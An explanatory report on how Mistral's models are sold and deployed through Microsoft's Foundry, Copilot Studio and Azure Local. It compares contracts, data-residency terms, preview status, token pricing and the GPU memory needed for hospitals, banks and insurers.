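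Microsoft treats the older models differently. In May, it listed Medium 3, Small, Codestral, Ministral 3B and several early open-weight models as partner products. It classes these as "Non-Microsoft Products", and the developer sets the price and licence terms for models sold through the Marketplace. *mistral-medium-2505*, Microsoft's catalogue page for Medium 3, states that providers validate and maintain their own models, while Azure helps with integration and deployment.

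When a customer buys a model from a partner such as Mistral and Microsoft hosts it as a managed service, Microsoft processes the prompts and answers on the customer's behalf and does not share them with the developer. However, Microsoft may give the developer the customer's contact details and purchase information, including how much the customer uses the model. This might matter to a bank that wants to keep the scale of an AI project confidential.

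Customers cannot buy Marketplace models with free-credit subscriptions or with subscriptions from Microsoft's Cloud Solution Provider programme, through which resellers supply Azure to many smaller organisations. A regional hospital that gets Azure from a reseller may therefore be able to use Medium 3.5 but not Medium 3. Developers can also exclude particular countries.

Buying Large 4 and Medium 3.5 directly is less advantageous while they are in preview. Microsoft provides its previews without a service-level agreement and advises against using them in production. It also reserves the right to move every deployment of a preview model to a later preview or to the stable version.

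The data protection terms may also be weaker. In April, a moderator on Microsoft's support forum wrote that the company's standard data protection commitments generally do not extend in full to preview services (Microsoft, 2026). A moderator's answer has less authority than the contract, and this one was about OpenAI's models on Azure, but it is consistent with the warning in Microsoft's privacy documentation. A bank's lawyers should read the supplemental preview terms before anyone sends real customer data to Large 4.

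According to the latest confirmed release stages, Large 3 is the only general-purpose Mistral model that is both generally available and sold directly by Microsoft. A customer that wants production terms therefore still has to use a model that Mistral is retiring.

### The cost of keeping an insurer's data in one zone

Suppose the insurer sends 10,000 claims a day to Large 4, with 6,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens per claim. That makes 60 million input tokens and 5 million output tokens a day. On Global Standard, Microsoft charges $0.70 per million input tokens and $2.10 per million output tokens. Its US DataZone prices are $0.77 and $2.31.

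| Daily cost | Global Standard | US DataZone |
|---|---|---|
| Input | $42.00 | $46.20 |
| Output | $10.50 | $11.55 |
| Total | $52.50 | $57.75 |
| Total if 2,000 input tokens per claim come from the cache | $39.90 | $43.89 |

Confining the data to the US zone costs 10% more. Microsoft charged the same premium for Document AI, at $3.30 per 1,000 pages for DataZone and $3.00 for Global. If the EU DataZone price for Large 4 also carries a 10% premium, keeping the processing in the EU will cost the insurer an extra $5.25 a day, or about $1,900 a year. The insurer should confirm the EU price in its own Azure account, but even a 50% premium would add less than $10,000 a year, which is a poor reason for an insurer of this size to choose Global Standard.

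Microsoft charges a tenth of the normal input price for cached text, which the service has recently processed and can reuse. If 2,000 tokens of each request are the same instructions and policy wording, caching could save the insurer up to $12.60 a day on Global Standard, more than twice the DataZone premium. Caching requires the service to hold some form of the repeated text for a while, so the insurer should put general instructions in that part and keep personal details out of it.

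Reasoning, by contrast, raises the bill because AI providers usually charge for the model's intermediate steps as output. If Large 4 wrote 2,000 tokens of reasoning for each claim, the Global Standard bill would rise by $42 a day, or 80%. The insurer could reserve reasoning for disputed or suspicious claims.

Reading the paperwork could cost more than summarising it. Mistral AI charges $4 per 1,000 pages for OCR 4 through its own API. If each claim had three scanned pages, this would cost $120 a day, although Microsoft's price in Foundry may differ. Mistral halves its price for batch jobs, in which the customer submits many documents together and waits for the results. Seeking a similar saving through batch processing in Foundry could conflict with the insurer's location rules, because Microsoft classes batch processing as Global and may run it wherever it has deployed the model.

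Dedicated machines would cost far more at this volume. At an illustrative $5 per GPU per hour, an eight-GPU server costs $960 a day whether or not any claims arrive, about 18 times the Global Standard bill. The server would be cheaper only if the insurer processed more than 180,000 such claims a day, assuming it could handle that many.

The older model, Large 3, is cheaper than either version of this service. At Microsoft's launch price, the same claims would cost $37.50 a day. The $15 difference is small enough that the insurer should choose between the two models by the quality of the summaries and the terms of the contract.

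### What customers can change

Customers can change an application without altering the model by rewriting its instructions, adjusting the content filter, connecting it to other software or supplying it with their own documents. In retrieval, for example, the insurer's application searches its policy library for the relevant clauses and adds them to the request. The model can then answer from the current policy wording, and the insurer can update a clause without retraining the model.

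The insurer might also fine-tune a model on several thousand past claims, with summaries written by its best staff, so that the model learns the house style. For models that support tuning as a managed service, Microsoft reserves the tuned version for that customer, who can delete but not download it. If the insurer later left Azure, it could take its training examples but would have to tune a model again elsewhere.

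Location can be a problem for fine-tuning too. Microsoft lists Sweden Central among the regions where customers can run two older models, Ministral 3B and a 2024 version of Mistral Large, but every region it lists for fine-tuning them is in the United States. A European insurer could have run those models in Europe, but would have needed a project in an American region to fine-tune them on its claims.

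It is less clear whether Foundry has a ready-made tuning service for the newer models. In the Foundry catalogue, Mistral recommends Medium 3.5 for fine-tuning. At the launch of Large 3, Microsoft told customers they could tune it freely and export its weights, subject to Mistral's licence. The first statement describes what the model is suited to and the second what the licence permits, so neither establishes that Foundry provides such a service. Patience reported in July that access was for inference only and also that customers could tune the models. Both may be true if the managed service runs the models as they are and customers with rights to the weights can tune copies on other machines.

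Patience also reported that Microsoft's full distillation tools did not cover Mistral's models, and there is no public sign that this has changed. Microsoft has since added a more general option, Programmed Training, which is now in public preview. As Brady described it, the customer writes the training procedure, and Foundry supplies and runs the GPUs. A skilled team could in principle use it to train a small model on Large 4's answers, if the service supports the models involved and the licence and Microsoft's terms allow it. The team would have to write and test the procedure itself, which is much of the work a ready-made distillation tool saves.

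Microsoft is also starting to let customers run Foundry's open-weight models outside the managed service. In November it opened a limited preview of Foundry on AKS, which deploys these models to a customer's own clusters (groups of linked servers) running Azure's Kubernetes software. An insurer in the preview could choose the machines itself and still use Foundry's tools. OCR 4 is not eligible because it is proprietary.

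## Copilot Studio: a Mistral model hosted outside Microsoft

Mistral itself runs Medium 3.5 for Copilot Studio, whereas Microsoft runs Mistral's models in Foundry. According to Microsoft's documentation from May and June 2026, a Copilot Studio agent that uses Medium 3.5 sends data to Mistral, and Mistral's terms apply instead of Microsoft's.

### What the model does in an agent

Suppose a bank builds an agent to help its staff with mortgage questions. The bank writes the agent's instructions and connects the agent to a policy library and a loan database. An employee asks whether a customer can postpone a payment. The model processes the question and requests the customer's loan record. Copilot Studio fetches the record and passes it to the model, which may then request the relevant policy before writing an answer. Microsoft calls this process generative orchestration.

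The model therefore receives the question, the loan record and the policy. If the bank picks a different model from the menu, that may change how well the agent chooses its steps, how fast it responds and how much it costs. The loan record may also go to a different company, under a different contract. Microsoft has separate settings for the models that handle deep reasoning, generated responses and custom prompts, so the bank should check all of them.

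### An experimental release

Microsoft added Medium 3.5 to Copilot Studio on 28 May 2026, nearly eight weeks before the July announcement. Microsoft's *Mistral joins Copilot Studio’s growing lineup of model providers* called the model experimental and recommended it only for non-production use while testing continued. At first it was available only in early release environments, which receive new features before others. Microsoft's June list of models applied that restriction to several OpenAI models but not to Medium 3.5.

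Experimental models in Copilot Studio come under preview terms. They may respond slowly, time out or become unavailable, and Microsoft still charges its normal rates for use of published agents that rely on them. Microsoft also has a "preview" stage for models that might eventually become generally available, but its definition of "experimental" doesn't include that possibility. The July press release described Medium 3.5 as "now in" Copilot Studio without giving its release stage. There is no public sign that Microsoft had made it generally available by early December 2026.

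In June, the model's availability depended on the customer's region. Microsoft marks a model "cross-geo" if using it may require processing or storing data outside the customer's region:

| Customer's region | Medium 3.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6, from Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Europe, except the UK | Experimental | Generally available, cross-geo |
| United States | Experimental, cross-geo | Generally available |
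| UK, Asia, Australia, Brazil, Canada, India, Japan, Korea, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, South Africa | Experimental, cross-geo | Generally available, cross-geo |

A hospital in Lyon could therefore expect Medium 3.5 to process its data in Europe, while hospitals in London and Boston could not expect their data to stay in their own regions. The Boston hospital would have had a better chance of regional processing with Claude.

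### The settings an administrator must turn on

According to Microsoft, people who build agents see Medium 3.5 in the menu only after administrators turn on two settings, both off by default. First, a global administrator must allow Mistral as a provider in the Microsoft 365 admin centre, accept its terms and choose which employees may use it. Second, an administrator must enable external models in the Power Platform admin centre, which controls Copilot Studio's environments (separate workspaces with their own settings). Users also need a Microsoft 365 Copilot licence.

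Administrators must also allow experimental models, according to Topedia Blog's guide *Mistral AI as an external LLM provider in Copilot Studio (Preview)*. Microsoft's June documentation also required the "Move data across regions" setting for any experimental model.

This last requirement is awkward for a European bank that wants Medium 3.5 because it runs in Europe. The bank must permit data to leave the region, and that permission applies to the whole environment. Someone building another agent there could then choose a model that processes data outside Europe. The bank could reduce this risk by testing Medium 3.5 in a separate environment and blocking the external providers it doesn't need.

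An agent may keep running after Mistral is turned off. In documentation from March 2026, before Mistral was added to the menu, Microsoft explained that if an administrator removes access to an agent's external model, the agent switches to a suitable internal one, or fails if there is none. In June, the default model, which also serves as the fallback when a chosen model is unavailable, was OpenAI's GPT-4.1. If a bank tests its mortgage agent only with Medium 3.5, the agent could end up answering staff with a model the bank has never tested.

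### What Microsoft's contract no longer covers

Microsoft's *Connect to Mistral's AI models*, as it stood in May 2026, told customers that Mistral would process their data outside all of Microsoft's managed environments and audit controls. The mid-June version kept the same terms. Microsoft's contract still covers Copilot Studio itself, but it excludes the customer's use of Mistral's service from several protections:

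- **Data protection terms.** Microsoft's Data Protection Addendum commits it to handle personal data on the customer's instructions, keep it secure and report breaches. EU law requires a contract of this kind with any company that processes personal data on a customer's behalf, so the customer needs one with Mistral.
- **Data residency.** Microsoft promises many European customers that it will store and process their data within the EU and the European Free Trade Association (EFTA), an area it calls the EU Data Boundary. That promise does not extend to requests sent to Mistral.
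- **Audit and compliance.** A bank can normally use Microsoft's certificates and independent audit reports as evidence that a service is secure. For Medium 3.5 in Copilot Studio, it would need such evidence from Mistral.
- **Service levels.** If Mistral's service stops working, Microsoft owes the customer no credits for the interruption.
- **Copyright.** Under its Customer Copyright Commitment, Microsoft defends customers against copyright claims over what its AI products write, if they have followed its rules. A manufacturer whose agent drafts repair manuals would have to look for similar protection in Mistral's commercial terms.

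In its May announcement, Microsoft suggested that the model would help European organisations avoid the procurement work of adding a new provider. That may be true for billing, but a bank's lawyers and security staff would still have to review Mistral as a new supplier, and this review is often most of the procurement work.

### What Mistral's terms provide instead

Mistral AI's *Data Processing Addendum* (2026) replaces some of these protections. The version in force in May took effect on 12 March. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, found that a new version effective 27 July changed only four sentences. In September, it detected further changes, which mainly added a table of contents and headings.

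Under the addendum, the customer is the controller, which decides why and how to use the personal data, and Mistral is the processor, which must follow the customer's instructions. But Mistral may also act as a controller for certain purposes of its own, including training its models, unless the customer has opted out. The March version expressly excluded products whose customers were opted out by default, while the July version refers more briefly to a customer that "is or has opted-out". The new wording probably still covers customers who are opted out by default, but a bank should ask Mistral to confirm that it will not train on requests from Copilot Studio.

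Mistral may also automatically monitor its API for abuse unless the customer has activated zero data retention, under which Mistral does not keep requests or answers. The bank should ask whether this option is available through Copilot Studio.

The addendum lets Mistral transfer personal data outside Europe, to any country whose data protection the European Commission considers adequate and to other countries under legal safeguards such as the Commission's standard contractual clauses. Schneider (2025) reported in *Mistral starts processing personal data in USA* that Mistral had begun handling personal data on Google's cloud in the United States as well as in Ireland, previously the only location.

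Requests from Copilot Studio do not necessarily go to the United States. Microsoft told EU organisations in its announcement that processing would stay in their region, and its June list was consistent with this. But Microsoft's residency commitments exclude the service, and Mistral's addendum permits transfers. A bank that needs guaranteed European processing should have Mistral put it in the contract.

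Mistral may also add subprocessors. The customer has ten days to object and may do so only on reasonable data protection grounds. If the two sides cannot agree, Mistral may end the contract or withdraw the affected product. The right to object covers new subprocessors, so it wouldn't clearly apply if an existing one started processing data in another country. Schneider made a similar point about the 2025 change, which Mistral's revised terms did not require it to notify customers about.

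The audit rights are also limited. A customer must first ask for documents. If these are not enough, it may arrange one on-site audit a year by an independent auditor whom it chooses jointly with Mistral. It must give at least 90 days' notice, so a bank that learned of a security breach might have to wait three months to inspect Mistral's premises. The customer pays for the audit, and the findings are Mistral's confidential information.

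A more basic problem for hospitals is that it is unclear whether the addendum's description of the processing covers patient data. The description lists no "special categories of personal data", EU law's term for health records and other especially sensitive information, but it also covers any personal data that the customer processes with the product. A hospital should have Mistral correct the description before sending any patient data.

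### A European processor and an existing contract

Microsoft's terms can cover data that another company processes, as they now do with Anthropic's Claude models. Customers could at first use Claude in Copilot Studio on much the same basis as Medium 3.5, with Anthropic hosting the models outside Microsoft under its own terms. In January 2026, Anthropic became a Microsoft subprocessor. It still runs the models, but Microsoft's data protection terms and copyright commitment now apply.

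Microsoft calls a company that works under its own terms an "independent processor", which is the position Mistral was in. Microsoft also hosts some models itself, including OpenAI models on Azure. An EU customer therefore has three different arrangements in the same menu:

| | Medium 3.5 | Claude | OpenAI models hosted by Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company running the model | Mistral | Anthropic | Microsoft |
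| Contract covering the data | Mistral's | Microsoft's | Microsoft's |
| Microsoft's EU residency commitment | No | Planned by the end of 2026 | Yes, with exceptions for some models and features |

Although the existing contract covered Claude, Directions on Microsoft (2026) reported in June that data sent to Claude went from Azure to Anthropic's servers in Amazon's and Google's data centres, mostly in the United States. Once Medium 3.5 joined Copilot Studio in late May, a European bank that wanted one of these outside suppliers had to choose between Mistral, a European company that required a new contract, and Anthropic, an American company covered by the bank's existing one.

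On 5 November, Lamanna announced in *Bringing Claude models in Microsoft Copilot into the EU Data Boundary* (2026) that Microsoft would process European customers' Claude requests within the EU and EFTA by the end of the year. Topedia Blog's *Anthropic models in Microsoft Copilot move into the EU Data Boundary* (2026) added that Microsoft would turn the models on by default from 9 December unless an administrator had disabled them. Lamanna referred to Claude "across Copilot experiences" and did not single out Copilot Studio, so customers should confirm that the move covers their agents.

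If it does, Claude will offer European processing under a contract the customer already has. That would weaken Medium 3.5's location advantage, though some customers may still prefer a supplier headquartered in France.

Models from the same company can also have different terms. *The model picker is a data control, not a quality dial* describes some Anthropic preview models for which Anthropic acts as an independent processor. Anthropic keeps most requests and answers for up to 30 days, and material flagged by its safety software for up to two years. These models are off by default. By contrast, Microsoft announced in July, in *OpenAI models will soon be available as a subprocessor* (2026), that models run by OpenAI itself would come under Microsoft's terms in Microsoft 365 Copilot.

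Mistral could follow, which would give a European customer both a European processor and the protection of its Microsoft contract. The customer would still need to check whether the residency commitment applied. As of early December 2026, Microsoft had not publicly announced such a change.

### The promise of control in July

The July press release presented Medium 3.5 in Copilot Studio as a way for teams to choose a model "while maintaining control over how and where data is processed". Customers do have some control over how data is processed, since they decide whether to enable Mistral, which employees may use it, and which files and databases each agent can reach.

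Customers have much less control over where their data is processed in Copilot Studio than in Foundry. In Foundry, a customer can choose a deployment type that limits processing to the EU. The Copilot Studio documentation described no comparable setting for Medium 3.5, only a general permission for data to cross regions. Once the data reaches Mistral, its location depends on Mistral's arrangements and any terms the customer has negotiated.

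Mistral's hosting also affects how long the model will stay available. Mistral has deprecated Medium 3.5 on its own platform. If that platform also serves Copilot Studio, agents there could lose the model before Foundry customers do. In June, Medium 3.5 was the only Mistral model in Copilot Studio. Microsoft announced Medium 3.5's successor, Large 4, for Foundry in October, but there is no public sign that it has reached Copilot Studio.

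### Mistral elsewhere in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot is the assistant built into Word, Excel, Outlook and other office software. Microsoft's May documentation was ambiguous about whether this assistant could use Mistral's models. According to one sentence, customers could use the models "with Microsoft 365 apps and features", but the rest of the page described only Copilot Studio.

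Later evidence suggests that Mistral is not a choice in the assistant itself. In June, Microsoft gave examples of outside models in its Researcher agent, in Excel and in Cowork, which carries out tasks across several applications. All of them used Claude. In September, *New models and auto-routing come to M365 Copilot* (rquickenden, 2026) reported that Microsoft was adding new Claude and OpenAI models across Word, Excel, PowerPoint, Chat, Cowork and Copilot Studio, with Microsoft's own models to follow.

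Employees may still use Medium 3.5 without choosing a model, because an organisation can publish a Copilot Studio agent inside Microsoft 365 Copilot or Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting software. Someone who opens the bank's mortgage agent there could send a customer's details to Mistral.

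## Azure Local: running the models on the customer's own servers

Of the three products, only Azure Local lets a hospital or bank keep both the model and its requests on its own premises. When Microsoft and Mistral announced this option in July 2026, Foundry Local, the software that runs the models, was still in preview on Azure Local. Microsoft made it generally available there on 17 November, during its Ignite conference (Microsoft, 2026). Microsoft has not yet publicly confirmed that Foundry Local on Azure Local supports either of the models from the July announcement.

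### From the server to the application

A hospital that wants software to summarise patients' notes for ward staff, without the notes leaving the building, first needs suitable servers. Azure Local runs only on compatible hardware, a limitation that Techzine's *Microsoft scales up Azure Local to a sovereign cloud, or does it?* pointed out in spring 2026. Lenovo's ThinkAgile MX650a V4 qualifies, and the company's *Next-Gen AI with ThinkAgile MX650a V4 and Azure Arc-Enabled Foundry Local* explains how to set it up for AI models. The server has two processors and room for four Nvidia GPUs with 96 GB of memory each. The range also includes compact servers for factory floors and rugged ones for remote sites.

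The next layer, Azure Local itself, divides the servers into virtual machines, which behave like separate computers, and manages their storage and networks. A small site can run it on a single server, and Microsoft has extended it to thousands of servers for customers such as the American telecoms company AT&T.

A Kubernetes cluster runs on Azure Local. Kubernetes is open-source software that distributes programs across several machines, placing each program on a machine with enough memory and the right kind of chip, and restarts programs that fail. Azure Arc, Microsoft's service for managing computers outside its own data centres, links the cluster to Azure.

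Foundry Local is software installed on that cluster. Its main component is an "operator", a program that keeps comparing what is running with what the customer has asked for and corrects any difference. According to Microsoft's *What is Foundry Local on Azure Local?*, the customer defines a model in one entry and uses another to set how much capacity it gets and how applications reach it. The operator then loads the model with one of two engines, the programs that do the model's calculations. The default engine, ONNX-GenAI, works with or without GPUs, while vLLM needs GPUs and suits heavy traffic.

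The model's weights stay on the cluster's disks and, while the model is in use, in GPU memory. The hospital's ward software sends the notes to an address on the internal network, along with an API key or proof of the employee's Microsoft sign-in. In Lenovo's set-up, one small program running alongside the model decrypts the request and another checks the sign-in. The model then writes the summary, which returns over the same network.

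Applications send requests in OpenAI's widely used format. A developer whose application already uses that format with another service may only need to change the address it sends requests to. The application will still need testing, because the filters, the context window or the model itself may differ.

### Two products called Foundry Local

Microsoft also uses the name Foundry Local for software that runs small models on a single laptop, workstation or Android device. It needs no Azure subscription and normally serves one user or application. The version for Azure Local is a shared service that a technical team runs for many applications. Both offer the same programming interface, and they also had the same model catalogue in April, according to *Bringing AI to the Factory Floor with Foundry Local*, a post by a Microsoft employee (liranlyabock_microsoft, 2026).

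The device version was generally available in April, seven months before the server version, so a buyer who finds a page from that spring that calls Foundry Local ready for production should check which version it covers.

### What is ready after Ignite

The server version became available in stages. In February, Microsoft (2026) offered disconnected operation of Azure Local worldwide but restricted large models on Foundry Local to "qualified customers". A public preview for single servers followed in April. In June, Microsoft's documentation also covered clusters of several servers, but customers still had to request access.

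General availability in November covered only part of the product, as both Microsoft's announcement and InfoQ's *Microsoft Makes Foundry Local and GitHub Enterprise Local Generally Available* (2026) make clear:

| Part of the product | Stage in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Running models on site, with a model catalogue | General availability |
| Agentic Retrieval, which searches the customer's documents and cites them | General availability |
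| Agent service, for building and coordinating agents | Preview |
| Guardrails, which apply safety rules to the models' use | Preview |
| Moving an existing system from connected to disconnected operation | Preview |
| Support for Nvidia's HGX B300 servers | Announced without a date |

The hospital can therefore put into production a note summariser or a tool that answers questions from its own clinical guidelines. An agent that reads a referral, checks the calendar and books an appointment would need Microsoft's preview software or code the hospital writes itself. Connectors to on-site email, document and database servers were also in preview in October, according to Microsoft's *Advancing sovereign AI with Foundry Local and Azure Local* (2026).

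Although Foundry Local is generally available, individual models on it may still be in preview. In the cloud, for example, Foundry is a production service, but Large 4 is still a preview model. The hospital should ask for the release stage of the exact model and version it plans to run on site.

### Connected and disconnected operation

A connected system keeps patients' notes on site but relies on Azure for administration. A fully disconnected system brings the administration on site as well:

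| | Connected to Azure | Fully disconnected |
|---|---|---|
| Administration | Azure, through Azure Arc | Control software on the customer's servers |
| Software and models | Downloads from Microsoft, with a catalogue that can update itself | Packages that staff import |
| Updates to Foundry Local | Automatic, or installed by staff | Installed by staff |
| Sign-in | Microsoft Entra ID or API keys | Local identity system or API keys |
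| Operating records | Some management data goes to Azure | All records stay on site |

Connected customers can install Foundry Local as an Azure Arc extension or with Helm, a common packaging tool for Kubernetes. Microsoft updates the extension automatically, while Helm lets the customer's own staff decide when to update. In the April preview, Microsoft recommended the extension for factories without Kubernetes specialists and Helm for teams that wanted precise control. A hospital that has to repeat its safety tests after every change might want that control.

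Even a connected system can work through a short network failure, because the model is already on the local disks and the software checks API keys without contacting Azure. The software also caches the information it needs to check employees' Microsoft sign-ins. Lenovo promises only that this cache will cover short outages, so a customer that expects to be offline for days needs another way to identify its users.

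The customer must also register a connected cluster in an Azure region. In June, Microsoft offered 18 regions for this, including Ireland, the Netherlands and Britain, but none in France, Germany or Sweden. A hospital in Lyon could run the model on its own servers while Azure stored the system's management records in another country.

### Installing a system with no outside connection

To get a system that runs "fully disconnected," a customer still needs an active Azure subscription and Microsoft's approval before downloading the installation files, according to Microsoft's *Acquire disconnected operations for Azure Local*. In late 2025, during the preview, Microsoft promised a decision on each application within ten business days.

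The download includes a virtual appliance, a ready-made virtual machine that does the administrative work Azure would otherwise do. The appliance needs its own hardware, called the management cluster. In the preview, Microsoft recommended at least 96 GB of RAM in each of the cluster's servers, in addition to whatever the AI models require.

Staff then download a separate package for Foundry Local and import it into a software store inside the site. Microsoft's *Deploy Foundry Local as an Azure Arc extension in a disconnected environment* describes the next steps, which are to install two programs that issue and distribute security certificates, and then Foundry Local itself. If applications outside the cluster need to reach the model, staff must also install and maintain an ingress controller, which directs traffic into the cluster. The current release uses the NGINX controller, which Microsoft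 plans to replace, so the hospital will eventually have to migrate.

A customer can also start connected and disconnect later. In the preview announced at Ignite, the customer moves administration to a local control system while its applications, virtual machines and stored data remain in place. *Microsoft adds EU access oversight and offline AI to its sovereign cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026) described this in October as switching between the two modes, but Microsoft's November announcement mentions only the move from connected to disconnected. A bank that must be able to work offline from the first day should not depend on a preview feature.

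### Paying for it

Lenovo points out that an open-weight model on the customer's own hardware has no charge per token. The cost therefore stays much the same in a busy month, but the hospital also pays for the servers when they are idle at night. It still needs to budget for Azure Local, support, electricity and any commercial licence for the model.

Mistral charges by the page for its proprietary OCR 4 model in its own cloud service. A server with no outside connection cannot report how many pages it has processed, so the supplier could instead charge a fixed fee or ask the customer's staff to submit a usage record. OCR 4 has no public price on Azure Local. A buyer should also ask what happens to an offline model when its licence expires.

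### What the cloud service does that the local one does not

Azure Local's equivalent of Foundry's content filter is still in preview, and customers choose the model that does the filtering. That model also uses computing power, so stricter filtering may leave less for the main model. For now, a hospital that wants production support for everything it uses would have to supply its own filter.

Microsoft also cannot review requests for abuse if it never receives them. This helps confidentiality, but the hospital must then decide how to detect employees who misuse the system. It must also decide whether to store requests, because a log containing patients' notes would need the same protection as the medical records.

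Monitoring needs similar care. Foundry's cloud version now includes Insights, which Brady describes as a way to find recurring problems in the records of an agent's work. Microsoft did not list Insights among Foundry Local's features at Ignite. Standard Kubernetes tools can show whether a server is running out of memory, but not whether the summaries leave out allergies. Someone at the hospital has to check samples of the summaries against the original notes to find such omissions.

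Foundry Local is also for inference only. A manufacturer that wants to fine-tune a model on its maintenance reports must train it with other software and then import the result, if Foundry Local supports it. Techzine noted that Azure OpenAI, the database service Cosmos DB and the data analysis platform Fabric were unavailable on Azure Local. Microsoft has since made SQL Server generally available there and added previews of file storage and of another database, DocumentDB. Customers would have to partly redesign any application that relies on a missing service before moving it on site, despite the July promise that they could build once and move freely.

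### The work that falls to the customer's staff

In the cloud, the hospital would mainly look after its own application. On Azure Local, it also has to choose and buy the servers, install GPU drivers, manage the cluster, protect the keys and certificates, and replace failed parts. It must also plan capacity for sudden rushes of requests, because it can't move them to other machines as a cloud provider can.

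Security updates are a regular part of this work. In version 2610, Microsoft tightened Azure Local's security settings on both connected and disconnected systems to bring them closer to two published standards that auditors use. Staff must document and defend an exception for every rule a system does not meet, and the change should leave them with fewer exceptions. But stricter settings can also stop an older application from working, so staff need to try them on a test system first.

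A disconnected site means more work for its staff, who must learn about each update from outside, download it, check it and carry it in. If something fails, they must also collect the logs and decide which ones Microsoft's support engineers may see. A large bank may already have a team for this. A regional hospital that wants a model available day and night would need several people with Kubernetes skills, or a contractor with access to the system, whom it would also have to vet.

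### Which Mistral models can run on site

The July announcement did not name the models for Azure Local. Dastin and Patience both list Medium 3.5, and their accounts differ only in that Patience also lists OCR 4, which is proprietary.

Microsoft's technical documentation makes Patience's account plausible. According to Microsoft, Foundry Local supports models that customers manage themselves and endpoints that Microsoft manages, including proprietary models in "secured, local deployments". A supplier could therefore deliver a model without giving the customer freely usable weights. But the documentation does not show that Mistral has agreed to supply OCR 4 this way.

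There is little public evidence about which Mistral models, if any, are in the catalogue. Lenovo's guide lists "Mistral" among the available model families, without a version. Aspire, a Microsoft developer toolkit, lists Mistral 7B for the device version of Foundry Local. The listed edition of the model is for Intel GPUs, so it is weak evidence of what is available on a server with Nvidia GPUs. Microsoft's announcement at Ignite mentioned an "expanding model catalog" but no Mistral model.

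In its October announcement of Large 4, Microsoft listed deployment options only in its own cloud, though it also wrote in general terms of working with Mistral to reach further "deployment environments". Large 4's weights are public, and customers can bring their own models to Foundry Local, but only "supported" ones. The engine must be able to handle Large 4's design, and a disconnected site may have to wait for a new software package that adds this ability.

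| Model | Evidence for running it on Azure Local | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Medium 3.5 | Dastin and Patience | Probable, but a large company needs a commercial licence |
| OCR 4 | Patience only | Technically possible, unconfirmed |
| Large 4 | Public weights, and Microsoft's option to bring a model | Possible if Foundry Local supports it |
| Mistral 7B | Aspire, for single devices | Probable, but too old and small for most new projects |

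A customer with access to Foundry Local can check which models are available by querying its cluster. A customer that has not yet bought the hardware should first get the exact model and version written into the contract.

### How much memory the models need

A model's weights must fit into GPU memory for it to run at a useful speed. The space they take up is the number of parameters multiplied by the number of bits for each one, divided by eight to convert bits into bytes:

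| Bits per parameter | Medium 3.5 (128 billion parameters) | Large 4 (about 1 trillion) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 256 GB | 2,000 GB |
| 8 | 128 GB | 1,000 GB |
| 4 | 64 GB | 500 GB |

Quantisation stores a model's parameters with fewer bits, which shrinks the file but makes each number less exact, as rounding does. The loss of quality is often hard to notice at 8 bits but can matter more at 4. A hospital that tested Medium 3.5 in the cloud should repeat its tests on the quantised version, which may answer differently.

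The model also needs working memory. As it reads a request, it stores intermediate results for every token so that it does not have to recalculate them for each new word. This store, called the KV cache, grows with the length of each request and the number of requests in progress. As an illustration, take a dense model of Medium 3.5's size with 88 layers, each of which stores two sets of 1,024 numbers per token, at 2 bytes per number:

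88 × 2 × 1,024 × 2 bytes = about 360,000 bytes per token

A 10,000-token patient record would then need about 3.6 GB. A single request that filled Medium 3.5's 256,000-token window would need about 92 GB, nearly all the memory of one GPU.

Lenovo's server has 384 GB of GPU memory with all four cards. If the engine and other software take a tenth of that, about 346 GB remains. Medium 3.5 at 16 bits would leave 90 GB, enough for about 25 such patient records at once but not quite enough for one request of the maximum length. At 8 bits it would leave 218 GB, enough for about 60 records. One server could therefore have enough memory to run Medium 3.5 for a medium-sized hospital, although response speed depends on more than memory.

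Lenovo is more cautious. It recommends one 96 GB card for models of 7 to 13 billion parameters at 16 bits, and suggests quantisation or several cards for models of about 20 billion. A 13-billion-parameter model takes up only 26 GB, which leaves almost three-quarters of the card for working memory and other models. Medium 3.5 at 8 bits would take up a third of the four cards' combined memory, leaving a similar margin.

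Large 4 does not fit on this server, even at 4 bits, because all its parameters must stay in memory. Two servers would together have 768 GB, and Microsoft's software can split a model across several machines, but the parts then have to exchange data over a network, which is much slower than GPU memory. If the hospital also wanted a spare copy in case a server failed, it would need four servers, with 16 GPUs in total.

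The HGX B300 would suit Large 4 much better. It has eight GPUs joined by fast links and more than 2,000 GB of memory in total, so the model would fit at 8 bits with about half the memory free. At 16 bits, it would leave almost no memory for processing requests. Dell, HPE and Lenovo are to supply validated systems, but customers cannot yet plan around a delivery date.

The published examples for Foundry Local use far smaller models than Medium 3.5. In Microsoft's factory scenario, a camera system detects a flaw in a metal part and Phi-4-mini, with about 4 billion parameters, suggests a cause to the operator. In another, workers on an offshore platform look up safety procedures with a 7-billion-parameter model that needs 8 to 12 GB. Lenovo tested its server with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which is less than a sixth of Medium 3.5's size. These examples support the case for running AI on site, but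 they are weak evidence of how well a model as large as Medium 3.5 would perform there. A buyer should ask for a test with the intended model and a realistic number of users.

### Customer-run clusters in Microsoft's cloud

Azure Local is easy to confuse with Foundry on Azure Kubernetes Service (AKS), which is in limited preview. Foundry on AKS also runs models on a customer's "own" cluster, but that cluster is in Microsoft's data centres. The customer administers it, while the machines belong to the cloud service.

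Microsoft's *Run models and agents on your own Kubernetes clusters* (2026) describes a process in which a developer picks an open-weight model in Foundry, and Foundry sets it up on the cluster. The customer's technical team chooses the GPUs and the Azure region and applies its own network and security rules. A bank could therefore keep a Mistral model inside a network it already supervises, without buying servers. Microsoft has not named the Mistral models it supports.

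Foundry's agents can also run on these clusters, and Microsoft aimed to release that option in public preview in early December. Foundry manages the agents, while the customer manages the cluster, its network and its storage. Each session runs in a separate small virtual machine, so a fault in one is less likely to affect another. The cluster is still in Azure, so this option doesn't help a hospital whose patient records may not leave the building.

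### Hosting the weights without Microsoft

A capable technical team can also download an open-weight model and run it without any Microsoft product. It could use vLLM, one of the two engines in Foundry Local, on its own Linux servers. vLLM accepts requests in OpenAI's format too, so the hospital's ward software would need few changes. The memory calculation would be the same.

This route requires no Azure subscription, approval from Microsoft or Azure Local hardware. The hospital could buy an eight-GPU server from any manufacturer without waiting for Azure Local to support it. It could also install a new model as soon as the engine supports it, choose its own quantisation, and fine-tune the model on the same machines. For Large 4, whose licence lets most large companies run it free of charge, this may be the quickest way to get the model on site.

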